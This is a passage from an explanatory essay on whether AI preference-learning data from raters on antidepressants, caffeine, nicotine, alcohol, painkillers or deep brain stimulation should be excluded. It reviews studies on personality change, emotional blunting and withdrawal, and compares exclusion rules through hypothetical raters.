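The volunteers were healthy, so citalopram can't have been restoring a concern for others that depression had taken away. A developer therefore can't assume every change an antidepressant causes in a patient is part of recovery. The experiment also tested only a single dose, and SSRIs can make people more anxious in the first days of treatment but less anxious later.

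### Personality change during treatment

In *Personality change during depression treatment*, Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009) followed 240 adults with moderate to severe depression over a course of treatment. They randomly assigned 120 to the SSRI paroxetine, 60 to a placebo and 60 to cognitive therapy, a talking treatment. They used questionnaires to measure neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become distressed) and extraversion (a tendency to be outgoing and cheerful).

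Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression improved equally. Depressed people may describe their personalities more gloomily just because they are depressed, but this would affect equally improved patients the same way whichever treatment they received, so it doesn't explain all of the change. Depression in the placebo group fell by 1.2 standard deviations, a large improvement, but neuroticism fell by only 0.18.

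Paroxetine no longer had a significant advantage over placebo in treating depression once the researchers accounted for the change in neuroticism. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness*, SSRIs may lift depression by changing personality directly, or they may act on something that underlies both.

A reanalysis in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* still found an effect on neuroticism after adjusting for several measures of psychological symptoms, but it used the same patients, so it is not independent confirmation. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* found no major direct effect of a similar drug on neuroticism in healthy relatives of people with depression. Those relatives already had low neuroticism, so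 the drug may have had little to change.

Cognitive therapy also changed personality more than the placebo did, but it leaves nothing in the blood. An exclusion rule would therefore delete the answers of patients who became less anxious on paroxetine and keep those of patients who became less anxious through therapy. It would also treat two drugs differently. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* found that neuroticism had fallen in both groups after six weeks. The body clears psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, within about a day, while people take escitalopram daily, so a blood test in the sixth week would detect a drug only in the escitalopram group.

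### Blunted feelings

Some people find that antidepressants dull pleasant feelings as well as painful ones. When Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 patients taking antidepressants, nearly half reported this "emotional blunting". *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a disagreement about the cause. In one set of interviews, most people blamed their medication. But in the survey, patients with more remaining depression reported more blunting, so some of the blunting may be a symptom of depression that treatment has failed to remove.

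Trials with healthy volunteers avoid this problem because the volunteers aren't depressed. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* reports one in which 32 people took escitalopram and 34 took a placebo for at least three weeks. In two tasks, they learned by trial and error which options were rewarded. Past wins and losses had less influence on the escitalopram group's next choice. The review *SSRIs* suggests that the drug may relieve emotional pain partly by making people less sensitive to rewards.

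Related experiments support the same conclusion. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, 64 volunteers took part in a similar trial, and those on escitalopram learned less from punishment. In *Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli*, McCabe, Mishor and colleagues (2010) gave 45 volunteers citalopram, reboxetine (an antidepressant that does not act mainly on serotonin) or a placebo. After a week, citalopram had reduced the response to the sight and taste of chocolate in brain regions that process reward, but reboxetine had not. Weaker brain activity does not prove that the volunteers enjoyed the chocolate less.

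Blunting creates a difficulty for value learning because the noisy-rational rule predicts a choice from β multiplied by the difference in reward. Suppose a father chooses an afternoon with his children over an afternoon alone 90% of the time before treatment and 75% of the time during it. The product β × (r(A) − r(B)) has halved, from about 2.2 to 1.1. The labels fit equally well whether he values their company half as much as before or values it as much as ever but chooses less consistently.

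Asking him might help, but his answer could be hard to interpret. *I want to live life, not just be in it!*, a study of people who reduced or stopped psychiatric medication, describes Hannah, who felt nothing for her children or partner while taking medication, though she knew that she loved them. A machine could reasonably give more weight to what she knew than to what she felt, but this would be a normative assumption.

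### What depression does to choices

Nadia's untreated answers may not be a good guide to her values either. In a 2012 experiment, Michael Treadway and colleagues let people choose between an easy task for a small payment and a tiring one for a larger payment. People with depression chose the tiring task less often than healthy people did, and made less use of information about the size and likelihood of the reward.

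In 2013, Quentin Huys and colleagues reanalysed several experiments on learning from rewards. Depressed people learned at about the usual speed, but rewards influenced them less. The escitalopram trials found that the drug had a similar effect on healthy people, which suggests that SSRIs do not simply reverse the effects of depression. Recovery may also be incomplete in ways that patients do not notice. *Exploring the effects of depression and treatment of depression in reinforcement learning* describes people who had recovered and were taking no medication. They rated a pleasant stimulus as other people did, but parts of their brains that process reward responded to it less.

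When Nadia turns down a dinner in January, her reason affects what a machine should learn. She may wrongly believe that her friends only invited her out of pity, and if a friend could convince her otherwise, she might go. She may also expect not to enjoy the evening, and she could be right, since she will still be depressed when she gets there. Her refusal is then decent evidence about that evening but poor evidence about how she wants to spend the next ten years. A developer who deletes all her January answers loses information that could help a machine treat her considerately while she is ill.

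Depression can affect some people's choices about medical treatment much more than others'. In 1994, Linda Ganzini and colleagues asked older patients with major depression whether they would want various life-sustaining treatments, then asked again after treating the depression. Most of those who recovered did not want such treatment any more than before. About a quarter of the patients did, and they had initially been more severely depressed and more hopeless, and had tended to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits. Many depressed people's refusals therefore seem to be stable, and a rule that discarded every decision made during depression would discard those too.

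*Suffering, authenticity, and physician assisted suicide* takes the stricter view that major depression is incompatible with being authentic, partly because people who recover often say they were not themselves while depressed. This argument fits patients whose illness has a clear beginning and end better than it fits those who have been depressed for as long as they can remember.

### Feeling like oneself on Prozac

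In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a patient he calls Tess, who grew up in poverty with an alcoholic father and suffered abuse. She did well at work but became depressed in her early thirties. On Prozac, an SSRI, she recovered and became more confident than she had ever been. According to *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, she stopped the drug after nine months and continued to do well. About eight months later, she told Kramer that she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself."

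Kramer told the President's Council on Bioethics that some patients felt better on an SSRI than they had before they fell ill. He used the term "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for giving someone a drug to move them from one normal state to another that they prefer or that society rewards more. He was uneasy about this but found it hard to say why, since nobody objects when psychotherapy makes a melancholy person more cheerful.

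A developer could keep the episodes in which Tess says she feels like herself. This would keep the answers she gave while on Prozac and cast doubt on most of the earlier ones. Other people would want their answers on medication left out instead. Oliver, a participant in the study of people reducing their medication, compared his medication to a pressure cap that held down who he really was. In *'In my life antidepressants have been…'*, one person found the side effects so frightening that going back to depression was a relief. This approach at least gives people a say, but a blood test wouldn't help, because Tess and Oliver could have the same amount of a drug in their blood.

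Elliott doubts that feeling like oneself is as informative as it seems. He heard similar words from bodybuilders who took steroids and from people who had surgery to stop blushing, and concluded that this is just how people now talk about changing themselves. He also thinks that feeling bad can be the right response to one's life. In an example he borrows from the novelist Walker Percy, two men in a New Jersey suburb have good jobs and relationships, but one feels at home and the other feels homeless. A psychiatrist's questionnaire would show that the second man is worse off, but Percy thinks the man may be in a predicament and have correctly noticed that something is missing.

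If Elliott is right, the second man's unhappy answers may be his most valuable, and a machine that learned only from his contented answers on Prozac would help him keep the life he was unhappy with. Elliott accepts that real depression exists and that drugs can relieve it, and he leaves open whether SSRIs dull this sort of alienation. A developer who used his view to choose data would have to judge whether a man is right to be unhappy with his life, and few people would want a software company to do this.

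In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) is much less worried about such changes. He distinguishes numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time, from narrative identity, which is a person's sense of who they are and what matters to them. Losing numerical identity would amount to dying, but an SSRI could at most change a person's narrative identity, as a career or a divorce might. DeGrazia thinks some of the alarm about drugs that "change who you are" comes from confusing the two.

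DeGrazia also denies that people have core traits they must never alter. In his example, Chris has had years of psychotherapy and wants to use an SSRI to become more confident and less anxious. DeGrazia holds that if Chris chooses this autonomously, the more confident personality is authentically his. In a book published the same year, he adds that to act autonomously, people must identify with the desires they act on, and must not do so mainly because of influences they would reject on careful reflection.

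A developer who followed DeGrazia would keep the answers Chris gave while on the drug. But the same reasoning could also justify keeping some answers given while drunk. Mina, who speaks frankly to her colleagues after two glasses of wine, might drink because she wants to be frank, and on reflection see nothing wrong with it. A person who chooses to start an antidepressant also may not accept all of its effects. Chris could take it to become more confident and later discover that music no longer moves him.

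Levy (2011) tries to show that we need not choose between the views that people discover a true self and that they create one. Even if everyone has a deep essence, a drug might bring their outward self into line with it, so taking the drug could make them more authentic on either view. This is a good reply to the claim that antidepressants must make people inauthentic. It is less useful for sorting data, because the developer would already have to know Tess's essence to see whether her answers on Prozac match it. Critics have accepted that drugs can promote authenticity on both views but doubt that we can always avoid choosing between the views.

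It may be easier to ask whether a particular feeling is authentic than whether a whole self is. *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity* describes philosophers who ask whether an emotion is authentic when a drug helped produce it. This narrower question suits preference labels, since each label usually concerns one subject. Chris's answers about parties could be authentic even if his indifference to music is a side effect.

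### Gambling, stimulants and an electrode

A prescription does not show that a drug restores someone's agency. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Some patients take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine and help them move. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* lists compulsive behaviour among the drawbacks of drug treatment. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating in 17% of those taking dopamine agonists and 7% of those who were not.

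The patients were not randomly assigned to their drugs, but doctors have seen many patients stop gambling after reducing or stopping the medication. The same drug can therefore help a man button his own shirt and lead him to gamble away his savings. A blood test for the drug would flag all of his choices, along with those of the 83% of patients on these drugs who have no such problem. It would make more sense to question his choices about gambling and keep those about what to wear.

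Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, may have subtler effects. In a second experiment with 86 healthy people, Crockett and colleagues found that the placebo group minded shocks to a stranger more than shocks to themselves. In the levodopa group, this difference was not significant, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session. The evidence for this effect (p = 0.040) is weaker than the evidence for citalopram's.

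Stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) wear off within hours, so a developer could compare a person's medicated and unmedicated answers on the same day. People disagree about which answers are more their own. When Ineke Bolt and Maartje Schermer interviewed adults with ADHD for a 2009 paper, some felt more like themselves on medication and others felt less like themselves. Some of the second group still took it for work and stopped when they could.

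Stimulants do not help everyone think better. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave them to healthy adults and asked them to pack the most valuable combination of items into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, participants worked harder but chose items worth less in total. A blood test can't distinguish a patient whom a stimulant helps to concentrate from a student whose choices it makes worse.

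The hardest case is deep brain stimulation, a drug-free treatment for Parkinson's disease in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a small region of the brain. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* reports that about 4% of patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target, develop hypomania, a mild form of mania. Doctors can often relieve such symptoms by reducing the stimulation or moving it slightly, according to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*.

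This did not work for a 62-year-old Dutch man whom Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) describe in *Manipulation of mental competence*. With enough stimulation to let him move, he was manic, believed he was extremely important and ran up serious debts. With less, his judgement returned but he could not leave his bed. No setting in between avoided both problems. When the stimulation was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose to live with it on. They had him legally committed to a psychiatric ward, as he wished.

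The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient might have felt authentic with stimulation and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it is not based on anything the patient said. He may simply have preferred walking to lying in bed.

He made this decision with sound judgement, so it is good evidence that he preferred life with stimulation. But preferring to live in a state does not mean endorsing every choice one makes in it. A machine that respects his decision should not also infer that he wanted to be in debt, particularly as he had accepted being in a ward where other people could restrain him.

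### Testing whether a treatment restores someone

The debates about these patients suggest that, instead of using a blood test, a developer could ask whether the person endorses the treated state both on and off treatment, whether the choices made during treatment fit the person's earlier values, or whether the treatment has restored lost abilities.

| Person | Endorsed in both states? | Fits earlier values? | Abilities regained? |
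|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia on citalopram | Yes, if she wanted treatment when ill and is glad of it now | Yes, if she used to see her friends often | Probably |
| Tess on Prozac | Apparently, since she asked for it when off it | No, she had never been so confident | Partly, and she also gained new ones |
| A patient who gambles on a dopamine agonist | Perhaps the movement, but not the gambling | Not if he never used to gamble | Movement, but not self-control |
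| The Dutch patient with stimulation on | He chose it when off, but gave no known approval of his manic choices | Probably not | Movement, but not judgement |

Endorsement in both states is the most respectful of the tests, because it relies on the person's own opinion. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, similarly argue that the important question about a changed identity is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. But depression can make people feel they do not deserve treatment, and mania can make them certain they do not need any. Nadia might have refused citalopram in January because of the same illness that made her need it, and the drug would then have failed the test.

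Comparing a person's choices during treatment with their earlier values works well for someone like Nadia, who was healthy until January. It works badly for people who have had ADHD since childhood, because they have no earlier period without it. It also counts against anyone who becomes better than before, as Tess did when Prozac made her more confident than she had ever been. If Nadia saw her friends 70% of the time before her illness and 85% on citalopram, the 15-point increase could be an effect of the drug, or she could have learned from being ill that she values company more.

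In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) offer a more flexible version, in which even a radical change can be authentic if it makes rational sense to the person. Nadia could explain why loneliness taught her to value company, but someone who suddenly loves gambling after starting a new pill may have no such explanation. However, people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that a change is authentic.

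Regained abilities are the easiest to measure. A developer could check whether Nadia remembers the options, concentrates long enough to compare them and uses information about likely rewards. Kramer similarly asked the President's Council whose consent to treatment is more impaired, a healthy person's or that of someone with poor memory, poor concentration and low self-esteem. Such checks can justify doubting particular answers from January. They can't show that the values behind the July answers are Nadia's own, since citalopram also changed the choices of healthy volunteers, who had no lost abilities to regain. Some results also depend on what counts as an ability, because Hannah might have passed every test of memory and attention while feeling nothing for her children.

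Suppose Nadia takes citalopram for a year. While taking it, she likes being calm and wants to continue. After she stops, she remains well, but she cries at concerts again and is glad to have her feelings back. She thinks clearly in both states, and before her illness she valued both calm and music. She prefers whichever state she is in, and neither her earlier values nor her ability to think clearly determines which preference should count.

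Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill have suggested that, in conflicts like this, we should assume the authentic values are the ones other people widely endorse. Pugh and colleagues doubt this. It may give the answer most of us want for a manic gambler, but it would be unfair to anyone with sound but unpopular values, and people could reasonably prefer either version of Nadia. Pugh and colleagues accept that their own approach has no easy answer here, but think others can still help by pointing out what is at stake in each choice. In Nadia's case, others might go back over the concerts she cried at and the months when she slept well, and let her decide how much each matters.

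## Caffeine, nicotine and where to draw the line

A developer who deletes answers from altered states has to decide which state counts as unaltered. The choice is not obvious for many daily coffee drinkers. Nadia can remember what she was like before she took citalopram, but they have not gone a week without caffeine since they were students and may not know what they are like without it.

The simplest reference state is a body with no drugs in it. This works fairly well for alcohol, because most people have none in their blood most of the time. But caffeine and nicotine also act on the brain, so a consistent developer would have to test for them too.

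### How much a strict rule would delete

Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* gives figures for American adults in July 2026:

| Substance | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Coffee, every day | 49% |
| Tea, every day | 21% |
| Caffeinated soda, every day | 20% |
| Energy drinks, every day | 9% |
| Cigarettes | 11% |
| Vapes | 9% |
| Nicotine pouches, in the past week | 4% |

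Many people belong to more than one of these groups, so the percentages can't be added up. Surveys also disagree about coffee. The National Coffee Association, a trade body, reports in *Coffee tops Americans' beverage choices* (2026) that 66% of adults had drunk coffee the day before. Its survey asks about a single day, which catches occasional drinkers, and its sample leaves out anyone who drank only tap water. Pao, Rybak and Sternberg (2025) report in *Principal Components Analysis of Spot Urine Caffeine and Caffeine Metabolites* that about 90% of American adults consume caffeine from some source on a given day.

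Caffeine remains detectable long after someone drinks it. The body removes roughly half of the caffeine in the blood every five hours, though this varies a good deal between people. If two cups of coffee produce a peak of 4,000 nanograms per millilitre, about 144 nanograms per millilitre will remain a day later (4,000 × 0.5^(24/5)). The laboratory test in Chen and van Breemen (2020), *Validation of a sensitive UHPLC-MS/MS method for cytochrome P450 probe substrates*, could measure 25 nanograms per millilitre. With a test like this, someone who drinks coffee every day would never test negative for caffeine.

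If raters resemble American adults, a rule that excluded every episode with detectable caffeine would therefore delete roughly 90 of every 100. Between 11% and 24% of adults use nicotine, depending on how much the three groups overlap. If nicotine use is equally common among people who avoid caffeine, also testing for nicotine would remove one or two of the remaining ten episodes.

Screening for other drugs would exclude still more data. Chen and van Breemen tested 18 batches of human serum, the liquid part of blood, that suppliers sell for research. They found caffeine in all 18, the anxiety drug alprazolam in 13 and the cough suppressant dextromethorphan in 8. Each batch mixes blood from several donors, and a single donor can contaminate it, so the figures don't show how many people take the drugs. But the researchers could obtain drug-free serum only from selected individuals.

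A developer could ignore traces and exclude only people who have just had coffee. According to the National Coffee Association, 86% of people who drank coffee the previous day had some first thing in the morning and 11% had some in the evening. That is about 57% and 7% of all adults. This milder rule would delete more than half of early risers' answers but keep nearly all answers given late at night, when people are more likely to be tired or drunk.

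### The morning without coffee

Adenosine is a brain chemical that makes people sleepy by attaching to receptors on nerve cells. Caffeine blocks those receptors. *The Effect of Caffeine Consumption and Acute Withdrawal* explains that the body responds to regular caffeine by producing more receptors and raising the level of adenosine in the blood, so the same cup has less effect, which is called tolerance. When a regular drinker stops, adenosine has more receptors to act on than it would in someone who never drank coffee. The drinker now needs caffeine to feel normal, which is called dependence, and the symptoms that appear without it are called withdrawal.

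Caffeine withdrawal usually begins 12 to 24 hours after the last dose and can involve headache, tiredness, irritability and trouble concentrating. *Caffeine and Headache* gives estimates that 24% to 56% of people get the headache. The review also describes a study of 755 Muslim caffeine consumers, 55.5% of whom had headaches on the first day of Ramadan, although hunger and thirst may have caused some of the headaches.

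Nicotine withdrawal starts sooner than caffeine withdrawal. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (Downey, Haynes and colleagues, 2022) reports that it begins within three or four hours and can last up to four weeks. A smoker who sleeps for eight hours may therefore wake up in withdrawal.

For a daily user, then, the drug-free state may be the impaired one. Pitsikas, Nguyen and Blokland (2026), in *Should Coffee Consumers Not Have Their Habitual Morning Coffee Before Testing*, tested this with 30 students who regularly drank coffee in the morning. Each came twice, a week apart and in random order, once after their usual coffee and once after having none since six o'clock the previous evening. A comparison group of 24 students, who did not regularly drink coffee in the morning, came once. In one test, the students had to respond as soon as a light came on:

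| Average reaction time (milliseconds) | Coffee drinkers, after coffee | Coffee drinkers, without coffee | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a finger from a button | 103 | 116 | 123 |
| Press the button under the light | 168 | 195 | 134 |
| Press the button on the opposite side | 181 | 208 | 162 |

The coffee drinkers were significantly slower without coffee than with it. They were also slower overall than the comparison group when they had skipped coffee, but not when they had drunk it. Skipping coffee had no detectable effect on how many words they remembered or how accurately they did a working-memory task.

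Some of the slowing could come from expectation, because the coffee drinkers knew which condition they were in and had answered an advertisement that asked, "Do you need coffee in the morning?" Pitsikas and colleagues did not test the participants' blood for caffeine. A delay of 27 milliseconds would also not matter to a rater who spends ten seconds comparing two answers. The experiment is better evidence against treating a coffee-free morning as the clean baseline than for the claim that skipping coffee spoils preference labels.

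People can also feel bad without performing worse. In *Effects of Caffeine and Acute Aerobic Exercise on Working Memory*, regular caffeine consumers had clear withdrawal symptoms after 12 hours without caffeine, but their working memory was no slower or less accurate. A session of aerobic exercise relieved some of the symptoms, and would not have added a drug that a blood test could detect.

### Help or relief?

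Researchers disagree about whether caffeine makes people sharper than they would otherwise be or only relieves withdrawal. In a typical experiment, regular coffee drinkers abstain overnight and then receive caffeine or a placebo, and the caffeine group does better. Suppose that people who never drink coffee score 100 on a test of alertness, and daily drinkers score 94 without coffee and 100 with it. The experiment would correctly show that caffeine adds six points for daily drinkers, but they would have scored just as well without it if they had never started drinking coffee.

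Several designs can help to separate the two explanations:

- Researchers can give caffeine to people who don't normally have any, since they have no withdrawal to relieve. These people may be unusual, though, because some avoid coffee precisely because it makes them anxious.
- They can give extra caffeine to regular drinkers who have already had their usual amount.
- They can have regular drinkers abstain until withdrawal is over, and then compare caffeine with a placebo.
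- They can give each person caffeine or a placebo for six days and then, separately, caffeine or a placebo on the seventh. Comparing the four combinations shows the effect of a dose with and without withdrawal.

Jack James used the last of these designs in a 1998 study. Caffeine did not improve performance, but people who had been having it every day performed worse when it was taken away. In 2013, Peter Rogers and colleagues gave caffeine or a placebo to 212 people who normally had moderate or large amounts and 157 who had little or none. Caffeine improved alertness and reaction times in the first group. It made the second group less sleepy but did little else for them.

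However, *Recent Caffeine Drinking Associates with Cognitive Function in the UK Biobank* cites studies in which caffeine helped consumers and non-consumers about equally, or helped consumers who were not in withdrawal. Most experiments can't settle whether caffeine just reverses withdrawal. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1* reviewed 63 studies and found only six that directly examined the question. Relief from withdrawal probably accounts for much, but perhaps not all, of what a morning coffee does for a daily drinker.

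A developer does not need to wait for the answer, because neither side thinks that a normal dose of coffee makes a daily drinker less alert. If caffeine only relieves withdrawal, the coffee returns the person to the level of someone who never drinks it, and if it does more, the person is sharper than that. Either way, the developer has no reason to delete the answers people give after coffee and keep the ones they give before it.

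Researchers have not agreed on a drug-free baseline. According to *Caffeine and Exercise Performance*, studies have required between six hours and ten days without caffeine. Withdrawal has hardly begun after six hours, is close to its worst after a day or two, and is mostly over after ten days, so "caffeine-free" can refer to three different conditions. In the nicotine studies that Downey and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured carbon monoxide in smokers' breath to check whether they had abstained. The highest reading allowed ranged from 4 to 11 parts per million, so a smoker with a reading of 8 would have passed in some studies and failed in others. Carbon monoxide comes from smoke, so the breath test would not detect vaping or nicotine pouches. Three of the studies also tested urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine in any form.

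### Spending, sugar and impatience

Most research on caffeine measures speed and attention, and much less measures what people choose. In a 2022 paper, Dipayan Biswas and colleagues reported offering more than 300 customers a free drink as they entered shops in France and Spain. Those who had caffeinated coffee spent about 50% more than those who had decaffeinated coffee or water. This is a large effect, but shops make it unusually easy to buy on impulse, so the result is weak evidence that coffee has a similar effect on how people compare chatbot answers.

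In the randomised trial *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, people were given a sweet drink with or without caffeine. After nine days of getting used to it, they could drink as much as they liked for 28 days, and those with the caffeinated version drank more throughout. The two groups liked their drinks equally. A machine trained on how much people drank would rank the caffeinated drink higher, while one trained on their ratings would find no difference. A developer would have to decide, without help from blood tests, whether consumption or ratings are better evidence of what people want.

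The evidence linking caffeine to risk-taking is weak. In *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers*, soldiers chose how much caffeine to have during a four-day exercise. Those who had a lot scored 13.5 on a measure of risk-taking, compared with 12.3 for those who had little. The gap did not change significantly during the exercise, so it may exist because people who like risk choose to have more caffeine.

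Nicotine research has concentrated on impatience, which psychologists measure by offering people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. Smokers are clearly more impatient on average. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* cites an analysis that puts the difference at 0.57 standard deviations, which means a typical smoker is more impatient than about 72% of non-smokers. But giving nicotine to non-smokers did not affect their choices. Impatient people may be more likely to start smoking, or years of smoking may make people more impatient. Either way, the difference probably does not come from having just smoked, so a filter that detected nicotine would mostly identify smokers rather than answers that nicotine had changed.

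Withdrawal could still make smokers more impatient than usual, and some researchers have written as if this were well established. Downey and colleagues found 11 experiments on people, and in only four of them did the researchers conclude that going without nicotine increased impatience. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes two of the four. In one, Matt Field and colleagues found that smokers became more impatient about both money and cigarettes after 13 hours without smoking. In the other, Richard Yi and Reid Landes found that smokers became more impatient about money, but not about cigarettes, after 24 hours.

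Yi and Landes found a fairly large effect on choices about money, 0.64 standard deviations, but only when the money was imaginary. The same smokers showed no change when they might really receive the money, and neither did smokers in the other two experiments that used potentially real payments. In the longest study, 61 people who were trying to quit became slightly more patient over four weeks. Downey and colleagues conclude that the effect of withdrawal is "probably small at most".

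The same review describes two experiments in which withdrawal shifted smokers' choices in opposite directions. In the first, smokers who had abstained for a day chose cigarettes now over money later more often than usual. They had to stay in the laboratory for several more hours and could smoke only the cigarettes they won. In the second, smokers who were being paid to abstain chose immediate cigarettes less often. Both groups lacked nicotine, but a cigarette was useful to the first and would have cost the second money. Their changed choices look more like a hungry person's choice of a sandwich than like a distortion.

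*Nicotine Acutely Enhances Reinforcement from Non-Drug Rewards in Humans* mentions an experiment in which inhaled nicotine did not change how people gambled for money. In another, smoking made people rate pictures of faces as more attractive.

### Painkillers and blood pressure pills

About 23% of American adults take paracetamol in a given week, according to *A pill as a quick solution*. Few people would think of it as a drug that affects their values. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a double-blind experiment in which students took either 1,000 mg of paracetamol, an ordinary dose, or a placebo, and then heard short blasts of loud noise. Those on paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would bother other people less, and felt less concern for others who had to hear it.

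Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, who had also run the noise experiment, later found in *A Social Analgesic?* (2019) that the same dose reduced people's pleasure in other people's good fortune. This extends the first result but is not an independent replication.

Experiments that measured behaviour instead of feelings found fewer effects. In *Acetaminophen influences social and economic trust*, paracetamol did not change how much people gave in a dictator game or offered in an ultimatum game. It did weaken the link between how much people expected a partner to repay them and how much they sent in a trust game. It did not increase the same participants' risk-taking, although earlier work had reported that it does. A developer who relied on the empathy studies might delete a quarter of a week's labels about comforting messages, while one who relied on the dictator game would delete none.

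In 2014, Neil Levy and colleagues argued that people worry about future drugs designed to improve morality but overlook the unplanned moral effects of drugs that millions already take. They reviewed studies of SSRIs, drugs that affect the hormone oxytocin, and propranolol, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and anxiety. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* summarises findings that propranolol can reduce implicit racial bias and make moral judgements less utilitarian, and that SSRIs can make people more fair-minded and cooperative.

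The experiment on propranolol and racial bias had only 36 participants, so it needs repeating. The drug's effects on patients may also differ from its effects on healthy volunteers, as Crockett and colleagues warn about the drugs in their experiments. Levy and colleagues thought the consequences could matter across a whole population but would be hard to evaluate, and called for more research. If the finding about propranolol is correct, a rule that excluded answers given under any drug with a moral effect would delete the less prejudiced answers of people who take propranolol for high blood pressure.

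### Five rules and four people

Derek, Susie, Graham and Viktor are four hypothetical raters. Derek smokes 15 cigarettes a day and had one ten minutes ago. Susie has just smoked the first cigarette of her life and feels dizzy. Graham usually drinks three cups of coffee a day but has had none for 20 hours, and his head aches. Viktor has a BAC of 0.12%, as he does on most evenings. Derek has told the developer to use his answers unless he is trying to quit. Graham has said to ignore him before he has had coffee. Viktor wrote one morning, while sober, that nobody should listen to him after his third drink.

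| Rule: delete the answers if... | Derek | Susie | Graham | Viktor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a test detects any drug | Delete | Delete | Delete, because of yesterday's coffee | Delete |
| the person passes a legal or clinical threshold | Keep | Keep | Delete if his symptoms justify a diagnosis | Delete |
| the state changes choices by more than a set amount | Probably keep | Probably keep | Probably keep | Depends on the question |
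| the person is not in their usual state | Keep | Delete | Delete | Keep |
| the person asked for this in advance | Keep | No instruction | Delete | Delete |

If answers are deleted whenever a test detects a substance, the result depends on how sensitive the test is. A developer who buys a more sensitive instrument will exclude more people, although nothing about them has changed. The rule also deletes the answers Graham gives today because he had coffee yesterday, but it will keep the ones he gives in three days, when the caffeine is gone, even if he still has a headache.

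Legal and clinical thresholds exist only where some institution needed one. Legislators have set blood alcohol limits for drivers, but no driving limit for caffeine or nicotine is in common use. Psychiatrists do have criteria for caffeine intoxication and withdrawal. According to *Interaction of Energy Drinks with Prescription Medication and Drugs of Abuse*, a diagnosis of intoxication requires recent use, usually of more than 250 mg, and at least five symptoms, while withdrawal requires at least three. These criteria rely mostly on how the patient feels, so a blood test can't show whether someone meets them. Such criteria are also conventions, and symptoms can occur below their cutoffs. The formal definition of a caffeine-withdrawal headache requires a habit of at least 200 mg a day for two weeks, but *Caffeine in the management of patients with headache* reports that symptoms have followed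 just a week of 100 mg a day.

A rule based on measured changes in choices is closer to what the developer cares about. For example, the developer might delete answers from any state that changes how often people pick an option by 10 percentage points or more. This requires an experiment for every combination of substance and type of question, and the table keeps Derek and Susie partly because researchers have run so few. Even with a perfect experiment, the developer would still need a reference state. Suppose Graham picks cautious answers 60% of the time after coffee and 48% of the time without it. The 12-point difference is over the limit, but it does not show which set of answers to delete.

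One way to draw the line is to compare people with their own usual state, which gives sensible results for Derek, Susie and Graham. A developer could record how much caffeine people have each day and flag any day more than two standard deviations from their average. If Graham averages 300 mg with a standard deviation of 50, a day without caffeine is six standard deviations below his average. But someone with irregular habits, who averages 150 mg with a standard deviation of 100, could skip caffeine without triggering the rule. The records would also need to be accurate. Pao and colleagues found that the best urine markers had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the caffeine people reported having the day before.

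This rule also penalises people who change. If Derek stops smoking, it deletes his answers until being a non-smoker has become usual for him, which could take a month or a year depending on how far back the developer looks. It would also have deleted Nadia's answers from her first months of recovery. And it favours Viktor's drunk evenings over his rare sober ones. That is reasonable if the developer wants to learn what he likes to watch, but not if he is checking the doses in medical advice.

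Advance instructions let people settle such matters for themselves. Under the Mental Capacity Act, adults can similarly refuse a particular treatment in advance, and can withdraw the refusal while they still have capacity. Following Graham's instruction takes almost no effort, since the developer can ask him again after lunch. Viktor's is more difficult, because he might have written the opposite in the evening. People also can't give instructions about states they have never imagined, and Susie did not expect to smoke. A paid rater's wishes matter less when the labels train a model for other people. If Viktor insisted that he checks doses perfectly well at 0.12%, the company should test that claim before accepting it.

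For everyday substances in ordinary amounts, the person's usual state seems the best default, though an instruction they gave in advance is a good reason to depart from it. Unlike a ban on detectable drugs, this approach keeps most people's data, and it does not assume that coffee drinkers express their real values only during caffeine withdrawal. Where misreading a question could harm someone, a fixed limit may be better, because whether raters understand the question matters more than whether they feel normal.

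### When an arbitrary cut-off is good enough

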